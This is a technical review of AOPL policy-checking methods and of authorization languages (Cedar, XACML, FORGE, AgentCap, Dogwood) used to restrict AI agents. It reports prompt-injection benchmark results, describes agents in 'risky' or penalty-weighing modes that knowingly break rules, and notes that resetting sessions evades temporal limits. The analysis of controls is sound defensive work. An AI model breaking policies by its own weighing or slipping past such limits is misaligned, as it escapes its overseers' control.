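A gap arises either because the policy has no authorization rules about the action or because it has some and none of them applies. In the first case, the policy's author gets a message saying so. In the second, the program lists the literals in each rule's condition that don't hold. The program won't run as printed because, in the rule for the first case, the variable E appears only under "not". Solvers reject such rules because nothing determines which values E can take. Adding the condition action(E) fixes this.

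If the action is neither contradictory nor underspecified, the checker tests whether the reified program entails either verdict. If it entails neither, the policy is ambiguous about the action, because some answer sets permit it and the others forbid it. For the colonel who authorized three missions, four of the eight answer sets permit command of any given mission and the other four forbid it.

The explanation program for ambiguity searches for two defaults with opposite conclusions whose conditions both hold and which no preference has disabled. The result depends only on the state, so the same pairs appear in all eight answer sets and the checker needs only one answer set. This program also has a misprint. The rule that looks up the two sentences uses the variable T2 for both and leaves T1 without a value, so a solver would reject it.

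The explanation program is reliable only after the entailment test has found a real ambiguity. Suppose the military policy also had a strict rule against taking command of a suspended mission. For a colonel who authorized a mission that is now suspended, that rule would block the permission and leave no ambiguity. But the conditions of both unranked defaults would still hold, and the explanation program would report an ambiguity because it doesn't check for strict rules.

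The same methods work for duties, with obl in place of permitted. Finding a duty to do something the policy forbids requires a different check, because obl(e) and ¬permitted(e) aren't opposites in AOPL.

### The military policy, case by case

The three diagnoses give these results for the action of taking command. Sentence 1 is the general prohibition, and sentence 2 is the colonel's permission.

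| Colonel? | Authorized the mission? | Strict rules | Defaults without a preference | Defaults with sentence 2 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | inconsistent: sentences 1 and 2 | ambiguous: sentences 1 and 2 | permitted |
| yes | no | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| no | yes | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| no | no | underspecified: neither sentence applies | underspecified: neither sentence applies | underspecified: neither sentence applies |

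For the colonel who authorized the mission, either faulty encoding would give the policy author the same two sentences, but the repairs differ. Ranking the two rules removes an ambiguity but not a contradiction between strict rules, because AOPL allows preferences only between defaults. To remove the contradiction, the author has to weaken or narrow at least one of the rules.

An officer who isn't a colonel and didn't authorize the mission gets no verdict under any encoding, because sentence 1 requires authorized(c,m) and sentence 2 requires colonel(c). Such cases are not rare. If a unit has ten officers, one of them a colonel, and five missions, each authorized by a single officer, the policy gives no verdict on at least 40 of the 50 combinations of officer and mission.

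Authorizing a mission is a similar case. The only rule about it forbids observers to do it, so it is underspecified for everyone else, and nobody ever has express permission. The author presumably meant to let other officers do it. The checker can't distinguish an intended gap from a forgotten one. Because it gives one message for each action in each state, a real oversight could easily get lost among dozens of harmless reports.

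The checker also does not compare the rules with the sentences. The permission for a colonel who did *not* authorize the mission exists only because the encoding is broader than sentence 2. Adding authorized(C,M) to that rule's condition would make it match the sentence but leave the case underspecified, so the less faithful version produces fewer warnings.

A categorical policy can still be silent on most of the cases it was written for. For example, the program for a policy with no rules contains only the facts of the state, so it has exactly one answer set in every state. The policy is therefore consistent and categorical, but it leaves every action underspecified. An author could always achieve those two properties by deleting rules. A policy that strictly forbids every action in every state passes all three checks, but an agent that obeyed it could do nothing.

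Tummala and Inclezan published a policy of eleven statements for a self-driving car that has the same kind of gap. Two defaults forbid driving well above the speed limit, two others permit driving on a green or yellow light, and both prohibitions override both permissions. The only strict authorization rule forbids rolling past a stop sign. The policy is categorical because every pair of opposed defaults has a ranking, no strict rules contradict each other, and no rule waives a duty that another imposes. But no rule permits driving at the speed limit on a road without traffic lights, so ordinary lawful driving there is underspecified. Stopping is also underspecified, because the policy requires it when pedestrians are crossing but has no authorization rule about it.

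Ambiguity and underspecification are properties of an action in a state, while categoricity is a property of the whole policy. One ambiguous action makes a policy non-categorical. But a policy that includes duties can be non-categorical even if every permission is settled, because two unranked defaults about a duty also produce two answer sets. Telling a policy's author that the policy "isn't categorical" is therefore much less useful than reporting on a particular action.

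### Mistakes in the formal claims

Inclezan supports the framework with a proposition that the two translations match. Each answer set of the original program should correspond to exactly one answer set of the reified program, and every verdict in the first should appear in the second. The match fails when a policy is inconsistent. For the colonel who authorized the mission, the strict rules give the original program no answer set and the reified program one. The difference is necessary because the program that explains contradictions needs an answer set to inspect.

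The proposition does hold for a consistent policy whose conditions refer only to facts about the domain. A default does not apply when the opposite verdict holds, so both verdicts can hold together only if strict rules produce both, which would make the policy inconsistent.

Consistency alone isn't enough, however. Take the two unranked defaults about command and add two strict rules:

```
permitted(appoint_deputy(C,M))  if permitted(assume_comm(C,M))
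¬permitted(appoint_deputy(C,M)) if authorized(C,M)
```

In the earlier case of the colonel who authorized the mission, the two new rules contradict each other if the colonel may take command. The original translation therefore loses the answer set that permits command and keeps only the one that forbids it, while the reified program keeps both. The original program has exactly one answer set in this case and in each of the other three, so the policy is even categorical, but the translations still don't match. Inclezan excludes rules with permissions in their conditions, but only after stating the proposition.

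The theorem that every strongly compliant elementary action is also weakly compliant has a similar flaw. It is false for inconsistent policies, because a program with no answer set entails both verdicts on every action, which makes the action strongly compliant but not weakly compliant. The published proof is correct for consistent policies but includes the mistaken claim that the theorem is "vacuously true" for inconsistent ones. Glaze and Inclezan later restated the result for categorical policies only, which is safe but stricter than necessary, since the theorem holds in any state where the program has at least one answer set.

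The second half of Proposition 2 also contradicts one of the paper's definitions. Inclezan calls a consistent policy categorical with respect to an action in a state if the program entails the permission, entails the prohibition, or has no answer set containing either. In the last case the action is underspecified, so a policy is always categorical with respect to an underspecified action. But according to the proposition, if a policy is not categorical with respect to an action, the action may be either underspecified or ambiguous.

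The proposition is false even if "non-categorical" describes the whole policy. It also states that the action is then never strongly compliant, but a policy that is ambiguous about one mission can expressly permit the command of another. The correct version is that if a policy is consistent, its conditions mention only facts, and it isn't categorical with respect to an action, then that action is ambiguous. The difference between an ambiguity and a gap matters to the policy's author, who can settle an ambiguity by ranking existing rules but usually has to write or widen a rule to fill a gap.

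Inclezan argues that a preference can't be the reason an action is underspecified, because it disables a default only when the opposite verdict follows. Two defaults that override each other are a counterexample, because together they produce no verdict. If d1 and d2 in the military policy were such a pair, the checker would correctly classify taking command as underspecified for c, a colonel who authorized the mission. The explanation program would then search the two rules for a condition that fails, but c meets them all, so the policy's author would get a warning with no explanation.

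A loop of three or more preferences can have the same effect. So can a preference that ranks a default about one action above a default about a different action, which the definition of AOPL doesn't rule out. An extra rule would supply the missing explanation:

```
underspec_3(E,R) ← rule(R), head(R, permitted(E)),
                   holds(b(R)), holds(ab(R)).
```

If this were paired with a matching rule for prohibitions and run only on actions already found to be underspecified, it would list every default that a preference has disabled even though its condition holds.

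None of these mistakes undermines the basic method. With the misprints fixed, it gives correct diagnoses for consistent policies with simple conditions and no odd preferences. But Inclezan says the framework detects faults "in a provably correct way", and the proofs cover less than the paper claims.

### The two restrictions

The framework assumes that rule conditions contain no permissions or obligations and that the value of every fluent in the state is known. Inclezan left the removal of both restrictions for future work, along with a user-friendly system for policy writers.

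The first restriction keeps the diagnoses distinct. Without it, an action can be permitted in one answer set and get no verdict in another, as happens with appointing a deputy under the unranked defaults and the first deputy rule alone. The action isn't underspecified by definition, because one answer set permits it, and it isn't ambiguous, because no answer set forbids it. The test with the two constraints would still classify it as underspecified, because the answer set with no verdict satisfies both constraints. Inclezan acknowledges in footnotes that mixed cases like this would appear.

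The second restriction is that the checker needs a complete state. An author who wants to know how the policy treats colonels in general, or an officer whose role in a mission isn't on record, has to fill in the missing facts in every possible way and run the checker on each version.

Tummala and Inclezan rewrote the reified translation in 2025 but kept both restrictions. They mainly wanted to cover plans with several steps, so they added time to the program. They also changed the test for conditions. In the 2023 version, a condition holds if all its literals hold. In the new version, it holds unless some fluent or unchanging fact in it is known to make it false. The two tests agree when the state is complete and the conditions mention only facts.

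Otherwise, the 2023 and 2025 rules can give different verdicts. If it is unknown whether a captain authorized a mission, the 2025 rules apply the prohibition on taking command but the 2023 rules don't. A permission is neither a fluent nor an unchanging fact, so under the 2025 rules as printed, a permission used in a condition can never make that condition fail. A rule that lets officers appoint a deputy if they may take command would then let every officer appoint one, including a captain who may not take command.

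The 2025 paper restates the proposition about matching translations, but the new version wouldn't rule out this error. Like the original, it requires every verdict of the standard translation to appear in the reified program but doesn't exclude additional verdicts. The paper avoids the problem with inconsistent policies by assuming that policies are categorical. That assumption also means that the new translation has no method for handling ambiguous policies, which Tummala and Inclezan again leave for future work.

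### From a framework to a tool

Tummala and Inclezan built one part that a checking tool would need, a Python program that translates rules from a text file into the reified form. This translation is harder than the example of r1 suggests. Real rules contain variables, so a label such as r6(L) stands for a set of rules, one for each location L, and the translator has to generate conditions that specify which of these rules exist. For a speeding rule, it has to find the literal in the rule's condition that supplies the speed limit, because the driving action includes the two places and the speed but not the limit. It also replaces comparisons such as ">" with named predicates, since solvers don't accept a comparison as an item in a list of conditions.

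The translator's output describes each rule's type, conclusion, conditions, preferences and penalties, but leaves out the author's original sentences, which the 2023 explanations depend on. The system also doesn't run the three diagnostic programs.

Two other systems from the same group can help a policy author indirectly. Glaze and Inclezan's system simulates how a cautious or a reckless agent would behave under a policy, so that policy makers can change the rules if they dislike the result. It comes with ten scenarios for the mining robot. Six people tried it and on average rated their understanding of the robot's plans at 4.5 out of 5. A simulation can reveal consequences that no check of the rules would flag, such as a long detour. But it can expose a contradiction or a gap only if one of the scenarios triggers it, and the user then has to work out which rules are responsible.

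The other system, described in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026), does quote rules to users. It explains the decisions of a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies. If a user asks why a nurse named Zelda has a certain Saturday off, the system adds a constraint that rules out that day off, solves the problem again and looks for policies that the new schedule violates. It then reports that a different schedule would have broken the rule that Zelda's days off must start on a Saturday. The wording comes from a sentence attached to the rule, much as in the 2023 framework.

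Twelve people judged two of these explanations. Nine said that each one made sense on first reading, but three wanted more information about the first and five about the second. One participant asked for all the reasons behind the decision instead of a note that other schedules might violate other policies. This is the closest thing to evidence on whether people can use messages built from rule texts, but it is weak. The participants read about a nurse's shifts, and none had to repair a policy.

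Even with a perfect message, the policy's author would still have to find the repair. Inclezan mentions suggested repairs only as possible future work. An earlier method by Domenico Corapi and colleagues proposes changes to a policy by learning from examples of how it should work in particular cases. Inclezan objects that people have to write those examples by hand, so the result is only as good as their coverage, whereas the AOPL framework works from the rules themselves. But the examples record something missing from the rules, which is what the author wants in a particular case. Without that information, no program can work out whether a lower-ranking officer who had no part in authorizing a mission should be allowed to command it.

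## Languages that give every request one answer

If the lower-ranking officer asks to command the mission anyway, the system that enforces the policy has to answer yes or no at once, even if the policy's author never thought of the case. Authorization languages such as Cedar and XACML are designed so that any policy written in them, however careless, gives one result for every request.

When a language guarantees one answer to every request, the guarantee covers every later edit to a policy, including rules from teams that never read each other's work. A check covers only the version on which the author ran it, and authors may edit a policy without checking it again. In AOPL, an undetected contradiction about one mission removes every verdict in that state, and two unranked defaults leave the agent with several answer sets and no instruction for choosing one.

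The guarantee also makes individual rules easier to rely on. In AOPL, a preference or a strict rule elsewhere in the policy can override a default that forbids something. In Cedar, no permission can override a prohibition, so a security team can add a prohibition without first studying all the permissions.

AI agents add another reason to give every request one answer. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from AWS, argues that a language model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits because it can make mistakes or follow malicious instructions. If a policy left two answers open, something would have to choose between them, and leaving the choice to the agent would make it responsible for enforcing its own limits.

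### Cedar: any prohibition wins

A Cedar request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource (the thing acted on). Each rule either permits or forbids, and can have conditions. The military policy's two rules about taking command might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"AssumeCommand", resource)
when { principal.rank == "colonel" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"AssumeCommand", resource)
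when { resource.authorizers.contains(principal) };
```

The Cedar language tests every relevant rule against the request (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). It allows the request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, and denies it otherwise. A condition can refer to the request and to stored data, but never to another rule's result, so the request and the data determine which rules apply. Those rules determine the answer, regardless of their order.

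| Officer | Unranked AOPL defaults | Cedar rules above | Cedar with an exception for colonels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel, authorized the mission | two answer sets | deny | allow |
| Colonel, did not authorize it | may command | allow | allow |
| Lower rank, authorized the mission | may not command | deny | deny |
| Lower rank, did not authorize it | no verdict | deny | deny |

The two rules give a definite answer for the colonel who authorized the mission, but it is the opposite of what the written policy intends. Cedar has no counterpart to AOPL's "prefer", so whoever writes the policy must first notice the conflict and then add the exception to the prohibition with `unless { principal.rank == "colonel" }`.

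Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, proved the main properties of this procedure in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A request is denied if any "forbid" rule applies or if no "permit" rule does. Evaluation always ends, and reordering or duplicating rules can't change the decision. The proofs are about a model of Cedar, but customers run separate code written in Rust, so the team feeds both of them millions of random policies and requests and looks for disagreements. The team found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through random testing.

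Cedar's design is less cautious about errors. If a rule's condition causes an error, for example by mentioning a missing attribute, Cedar ignores the rule. This is safe for a permission, but ignoring a prohibition may let through requests it should have blocked. If some missions had no "authorizers" attribute, the prohibition above would cause an error, and Cedar would allow every colonel's request for those missions. Cedar's validator can prevent this by checking the rules against a schema, which describes the attributes each kind of object has. This works only if the author uses the validator and the data matches the schema.

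### XACML: the author picks the tie-break

XACML groups rules into policies and policies into policy sets, and each group names a *combining algorithm* that merges the results of its members. Ramli (2015), in *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming*, defines the four common ones. They treat the colonel who authorized the mission differently:

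- Deny-overrides: any denial wins, so the colonel may not command.
- Permit-overrides: any permission wins, so the colonel may command.
- First-applicable: the first member that applies decides, so the answer depends on the order in which the author listed them.
- Only-one-applicable: exactly one member may apply. Two apply here, so the result is an error.

Permit-overrides gives the intended answer here, but the colonel's permission will also override any denial later added to the same group, such as a rule that nobody may command a suspended mission. A combining algorithm ranks all permissions in a group against all denials, whereas an AOPL preference ranks one rule above another. To make finer distinctions with a combining algorithm, a policy author has to nest groups.

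XACML's single result can be something other than permit or deny. Under deny-overrides, the result is "NotApplicable" if no rule applies, and it can be "Indeterminate" if a rule causes an error. XACML also records what the faulty rule might have decided (OASIS, 2013). If a rule that could only have denied the request fails while another rule permits it, deny-overrides returns "Indeterminate" instead of a permission. In the same situation, Cedar ignores the faulty rule and allows the request.

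A separate program, the enforcement point, then acts on the result. Ramli describes two settings. A deny-biased enforcement point grants access only if the result is "Permit". A permit-biased one refuses access only if the result is "Deny", so anyone who finds a request that no rule covers gets access.

Ramli also translates XACML into answer set programming, which makes it possible to see why there is only one result. Simplified, deny-overrides becomes three rules:

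```
deny           ← some_rule_denies.
permit         ← some_rule_permits, not deny.
not_applicable ← not deny, not permit.
```

The atoms can be numbered so that the head of each rule has a higher number than everything in its body. For instance, the two conditions about rules get 0, "deny" gets 1, "permit" gets 2 and "not_applicable" gets 3. A solver can then settle the atoms in order. By the time it reaches a "not", it has already settled the negated atom, so it never has to guess, and there is exactly one answer set. The circuit's two opposed defaults can't be numbered this way, because each verdict depends on the absence of the other and so would need the higher number.

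The printed version of Ramli's third rule contains "not deny" twice and omits "not permit". With that misprint, the program would still have exactly one answer set, but a permitted request would count as both permitted and not applicable. A language designer therefore has to show both that there is exactly one answer set and that it can't contain two decisions. Ramli's translation also leaves out errors, so the argument doesn't cover "Indeterminate".

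The guarantee is weaker for obligations, XACML's term for instructions attached to a decision, such as an order to log the access. Deny-overrides may process rules in any order and stops at the first denial, so the obligations it collects can vary between runs. OASIS acknowledges that the set of obligations "is not deterministic". The ordered version processes rules in the order the author listed them.

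### Datalog and the agent's history

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, reach a single result with more expressive rules. Their system, FORGE, intercepts an AI agent's actions and checks each one before it takes effect. Authors write its policies in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Anything that Datalog can't derive counts as false. One rule blocks a protected operation that nobody has approved:

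```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

FORGE requires negation to be *stratified*, which means that the rules must fall into layers and a rule may use "not" only on something from a lower layer. The engine applies the rules of the lowest layer until nothing new appears, then moves up, so "HasApproval" is complete before any rule checks what is missing from it. Rules within a layer can refer to themselves, because applying them only adds conclusions and the order doesn't affect the outcome. Two opposed defaults would each have to be in a higher layer than the other, so an author can't write them.

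FORGE can derive both Allow(a) and Deny(a). As in AOPL's reified program, these are separate atoms, so deriving both isn't a contradiction. A denial always overrides a permission. If FORGE derives only Allow(a), the action goes ahead. If it derives neither, it applies a default that the operator has chosen for the whole system.

The rules can refer to a graph that records messages, tool calls and their results, and which of these events may have influenced others. A policy can therefore let an agent send an e-mail based on a public document but block one that draws on both a confidential file and an untrusted source. A recursive rule can follow the graph's links back through any number of steps.

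Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with long lists of business rules. Three models each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, with and without FORGE. All of the agents had the written rules in their instructions, and FORGE enforced a Datalog version of them. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. Almost all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one action. Success in those was 31.1 percentage points higher with FORGE than without it. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason, and the agent can then try something else.

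AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether outsiders can manipulate an agent, produced a less favourable result. The team ran GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, five times over. In the following results, every agent also had a basic defence that kept repeating the user's request:

| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
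| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of allowed tools for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, policy on the origin of each action | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both FORGE policies nearly eliminated successful attacks, but even under the better one, the agent failed about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have completed. Both policies ran on the same engine, which gave every request one answer, yet the agent completed almost twice as many tasks under one as under the other. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the policy author's rules give the right answer. The experiments also compare enforced rules with instructions in a prompt, which makes them good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, but they don't compare a language that excludes ambiguity with one that allows it.

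### Faults that a single answer hides

In these languages, a conflict or a gap no longer shows up as a missing verdict. It shows up as a definite answer that may be wrong, so policies still need checking. AWS gives three examples from a shop whose agent handles refunds and discounts:

- A rule that can never apply permits refunds if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". The author meant "or".
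- A rule that allows everything permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items.
- A masked rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another rule forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition always wins, so the permission has no effect.

Cedar's *symbolic compiler* lets users find such faults without testing individual requests. It turns the rules into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values would make a formula true. To test for a masked permission, for example, users can check whether any request is covered by the permission but not by any prohibition. The solver either produces such a request or proves that none exists. Inclezan's checker, by contrast, examines one action in one complete state at a time.

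Cutler and colleagues had to keep Cedar simple to make this possible. Because the language has no general loops, the solver can, in principle, answer every question of this kind correctly. In their tests, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

The same method can compare two versions of a policy. Cutler and colleagues use a to-do list application in which interns may not create lists. Someone tidies the policy by moving this exception into the rule that lets people create lists and view the ones they own. The solver finds that the two versions differ on an intern's request to view their own list, which only the old version allows. AWS gives an example in which an edit allows more requests instead of fewer. A shop allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that the exception covers only orders of more than 200 items.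 An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, because the added condition narrows the exception even though it looks stricter.

Amazon has built this analysis into AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. AgentCore's gateway sits between an agent and its tools and denies every call that no rule permits. The policy feature became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The analysis runs when a language model drafts rules from an English description, and again when someone attaches a set of rules to a gateway. If the second analysis finds an error, AgentCore rejects the rules and describes the problem. Amazon thus combines a language that gives every request an answer with a report to whoever wrote the rules, much as Inclezan recommends.

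A check for masked rules can still miss the colonel's problem. The Cedar permission above covers all colonels, and the prohibition overrides it only for missions they authorized, so the permission still works for other missions and isn't masked. If the policy's author had followed the sentence exactly and permitted colonels to command only missions they authorized, the prohibition would override the permission in every case, and the check would report it. As with AOPL's test for gaps, the less faithful encoding produces fewer warnings.

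Ramli's test for conflicts would catch both versions, because it reports any request that one rule permits and another denies, even though XACML would resolve the conflict. However, it would also report every prohibition that an author deliberately added to limit a broad permission. Ramli's test for unreachable rules, by contrast, misses any rule that another always overrides. Ramli describes these rules as unreachable too, but the formal definition covers only rules that never apply.

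Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, check for a fault that involves several actions. Their system, AgentCap, issues an agent a short-lived token for each tool call it approves. A rule can require the agent to hold one token before it gets another, and can forbid it to hold certain tokens together. AgentCap approves a request only if it passes seven tests, so each request again gets one answer. But rules that look reasonable separately can conflict. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, AgentCap's static analyser found that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because the rule on prerequisites conflicted with the rule on forbidden combinations.

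Unlike the other checkers, the analyser also uses a list of *workflows*, the sets of permissions that legitimate tasks need. The policy's author can supply this list, and the analyser tests whether an agent could hold all the permissions in each set at once. After the team fixed a similar fault in a banking policy with 11 permissions, all six of its workflows were possible. Because workflows record what the author wants to be possible, the analyser can identify some denials as mistakes, but only for tasks that the author listed.

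### When a forgotten rule becomes a denial

The main objection to a fixed default is that it hides oversights. AOPL gives no verdict on most combinations of officer and mission in the ten-officer unit, and a checker can report each of these combinations as a gap. Cedar denies all of them. The policy writer may have intended some of these denials and overlooked the other cases, but Cedar returns the same decision for both.

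Defenders of the design reply that a denial is visible and safe. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that AgentCap logs every denial with a reason and returns the reason to the agent, which can look for another way to do the task. Cedar's log can also separate denials caused by a prohibition from denials caused by the lack of a permission. In Disselkoen and colleagues' model, a denial comes with a list of the prohibitions that caused it, so an empty list means that no rule permitted the request. An administrator could search the log for empty lists and review only those denials.

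In one of FORGE's tests, agents recovered well from a denial. Five agents were assessing evidence about drug side effects, and an agent needed approval before consulting a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries over 15 trials. FORGE prevented any unauthorized queries by blocking 40 attempts, after which the agents obtained approval and tried again, and all 15 final answers were correct. But this denial was intentional, and the policy allowed the query once it was approved. If the policy's author has forgotten to include a permission, trying again doesn't help.

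Two features of current systems also make denials less visible or more harmful. When an agent asks AgentCore which tools are available, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would always deny. AWS presents this as extra protection, since the agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't know about. But if the policy's author forgot to permit a tool, the agent never asks for it and no denial appears in the log. In AgentCap, every denial lowers the agent's trust score by 30%, even if the author simply forgot to permit the action. Under the default settings, an agent starts at 0.8 and loses all of its permissions after three denials. The team's sample banking rule allows payments only at a score of 0.8 or more, so a single denial would block payments until about 79 normal actions had restored the score.

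AgentCap also left more ordinary tasks unfinished. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it reduced successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, completion fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points. These figures come from one run per setting. They can't be compared directly with FORGE's, because GPT-4o without any defence was much more vulnerable in AgentCap's tests than in FORGE's.

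The reply is strongest where doing nothing is harmless and someone reads the log. It also applies only to forgotten permissions. If a policy contains a broad permission and its author forgets a prohibition, the default is never used and the request succeeds. Other ways of treating silence suit agents for which inaction is dangerous.

### Rules about sequences, and duties that no request triggers

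An ordinary Cedar rule checks only the current request. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that a tool call may be safe on its own but harmful after an earlier one. In August 2026 Amazon introduced Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood uses the same decision procedure.

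Amazon's documentation, AWS's *Temporal policies*, gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. Other rules can limit how often an action occurs or keep a running total below a threshold. The mining robot's rule about collecting gold before silver would look roughly like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"CollectSilver", resource)
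when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"CollectGold"::response{ output.success: true }
};
```

The AOPL policy depends on whether the robot has gold now, while the Dogwood policy depends on whether it collected gold in the past hour. If the robot drops the gold, the AOPL policy again requires it to leave the silver alone, but the Dogwood policy still permits it to collect silver until the hour is up.

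Dogwood keeps the guarantee of a single answer by resolving temporal conditions before Cedar evaluates the request. According to InfoQ (2026), it turns each condition into ordinary data, with a value taken from the record of events. The answer can still depend on timing, because the record shows an action's result only once the action is complete. An agent that asks to sell shares before the approval has come back gets a denial, but the same request may succeed a moment later.

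Rules about history can also go wrong in new ways. If no rule permits the robot to collect gold, its attempts are recorded as errors, the condition in the silver rule never holds, and the robot can't collect silver either. A reader can't tell this from the silver rule alone. A limit on the number of calls includes the current call, so a careless author can be off by one. Limits apply only within one session, and whoever calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, so the caller can reset the count by starting a new session. Amazon restricts the conditions to a 24-hour window and each policy to three temporal operators.

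FORGE's rules can refer to history too, but Datalog has no built-in support for time. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding temporal operators so that policy writers could state rate limits and deadlines without managing timestamps themselves.

An engine that only answers requests still cannot impose a duty to act. Dogwood can come close to imposing the circuit agent's duty to sound the buzzer by forbidding every other action until the agent has sounded it. But if the agent does nothing, it makes no request, so the engine has nothing to deny and the technician gets no warning. In AOPL, that inaction is a violation.

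## Agents that choose which rules to break

An engine that blocks every forbidden request can make an urgent task impossible. If the only quick route to an injured person runs through a street marked "Do not enter", the engine would make the agent arrive late or not at all. Tummala and Inclezan would let the agent consider the rules and how serious it would be to break each one, then choose the least serious violation that achieves the goal. They also suggest that policy makers could simulate such an agent to find weaknesses in a policy, since people also try to keep the consequences small when they break rules.

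Researchers outside the AOPL group agree that perfect compliance won't always be possible. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, distinguish conflicts in the rules, which designers can often settle in advance, from conflicts that a situation creates. In one of their simulations, an uncrewed ship has a duty to protect merchant vessels, but pirates attack four at once and the ship can reach only one in time. Even if the policy containing this duty were consistent and categorical, the ship could not protect the other three.

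### Behaviour modes

The first AOPL planner to allow such violations, from 2023, gave a human controller three *behaviour modes* to choose from:

- Safe: never do anything forbidden, maximize the share of expressly permitted actions, and only then look for a short plan.
- Normal: never do anything forbidden, find the shortest plan, and use the share of permitted actions to break ties.
- Risky: find the shortest plan and ignore the policy.

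Inclezan and colleagues then designed a small language in which controllers can define their own modes by ranking such measurements. It comes with five ready-made modes. "Cautious", "pragmatic" and "non-conforming" roughly match the original three. A "paranoid" agent does only what the policy expressly permits, and a "lazy" one fulfils its duties but accepts forbidden actions, though it keeps the proportion of forbidden actions in its plan as low as possible. In the example with four routes between two rooms, the paranoid and cautious agents take the four-move route on which every move is permitted. The pragmatic and lazy agents take a two-move route that the policy doesn't fully cover.

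Scoring a plan by the share of its actions that are expressly permitted or forbidden can favor longer plans. In one test, a cautious agent took ten steps to reach a room that a pragmatic agent reached in four. It made a detour to unlock a door because the policy expressly permitted unlocking, so the extra action raised its score. A longer plan can also score better despite containing more violations. By definition, a lazy agent would prefer a ten-step plan with two forbidden actions (20%) to a two-step plan with one (50%).

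In a simulated city, some cautious and pragmatic agents drove at 5 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. Inclezan and colleagues present this as the kind of consequence that policy makers can discover through simulation. But the planner counted steps and ignored time, so driving at a normal speed gave no advantage. A policy maker would have to work out whether the traffic rules or the design of the simulated driver caused the slow driving.

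### Changing the mode during a task

Glaze and Inclezan let the controller change the mode while the agent is working. Their mining robot must collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In safe mode, extra rules keep it on low-risk squares, while normal mode also allows medium-risk ones. In one layout, the robot needs 14 steps in safe mode and 12 in normal mode. In risky mode it needs only seven, because it ignores the danger and the required order. If the controller switches from safe to normal once the robot has the gold, and to risky once it has the silver, the robot needs ten steps. It still collects the ores in order, and the last switch only lets it cross a high-risk square.

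After each switch, the robot makes a new plan from that point. The program judges earlier actions by the mode in force at the time, much as new laws usually don't apply to past conduct. The robot's plans don't account for possible mode changes, so a safe robot that can't reach all three ores might not start at all. Glaze and Inclezan therefore made each ore a separate subgoal. The robot collects what it can and then waits, indefinitely if the controller never intervenes. In tests with an agent moving between rooms, the extra planning after one switch roughly doubled the computation time, from 7–10 seconds to 13–16.

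### Putting a price on each violation

An agent in risky mode treats all violations alike. Suppose a self-driving car has three plans for reaching its destination. It can fail to stop for pedestrians, enter a "Do not enter" street and later drive at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone, or enter the same street and keep to 45 mph. Each plan has four moves, so the agent has no preference among them.

Tummala and Inclezan extended AOPL with a statement that attaches penalty points to a rule:

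```
penalty(r, p) if cond
```

Here r is the label of a prohibition or an obligation, p is the number of points, and cond can mention only fixed properties of the domain. Strict rules can carry penalties too, because an agent can break them just as it can break defaults. One rule normally forbids driving more than 5 mph over a limit below 55 mph. Its penalties depend on the speed S and the limit S1:

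```
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 1) if S - S1 < 10
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 2) if S - S1 >= 10, S - S1 < 20
penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 3) if S - S1 >= 20
```

If a rule applies at a given step, the agent incurs its penalty in any of three cases:

- it performs an action that the rule forbids;
- it doesn't perform an action that the rule requires;
- it performs an action that the rule requires it to refrain from.

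The planner adds up the points over the whole plan. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties, whereas the 2023 planner counted it as one violation. If an author forgets to attach a penalty to a prohibition, breaking that prohibition adds no points.

The controller, not the agent, declares whether there is an emergency. In an emergency, the planner minimizes total time and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast plans. Otherwise it minimizes penalties first and then time. In an emergency, the planner will therefore accept any number of penalty points to save a single unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan suggest a third mode for cases in between, which minimizes penalties among plans that meet a deadline. As printed, its constraint misspells the name of the total time, so a solver would not enforce the deadline.

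### The same journey in two modes

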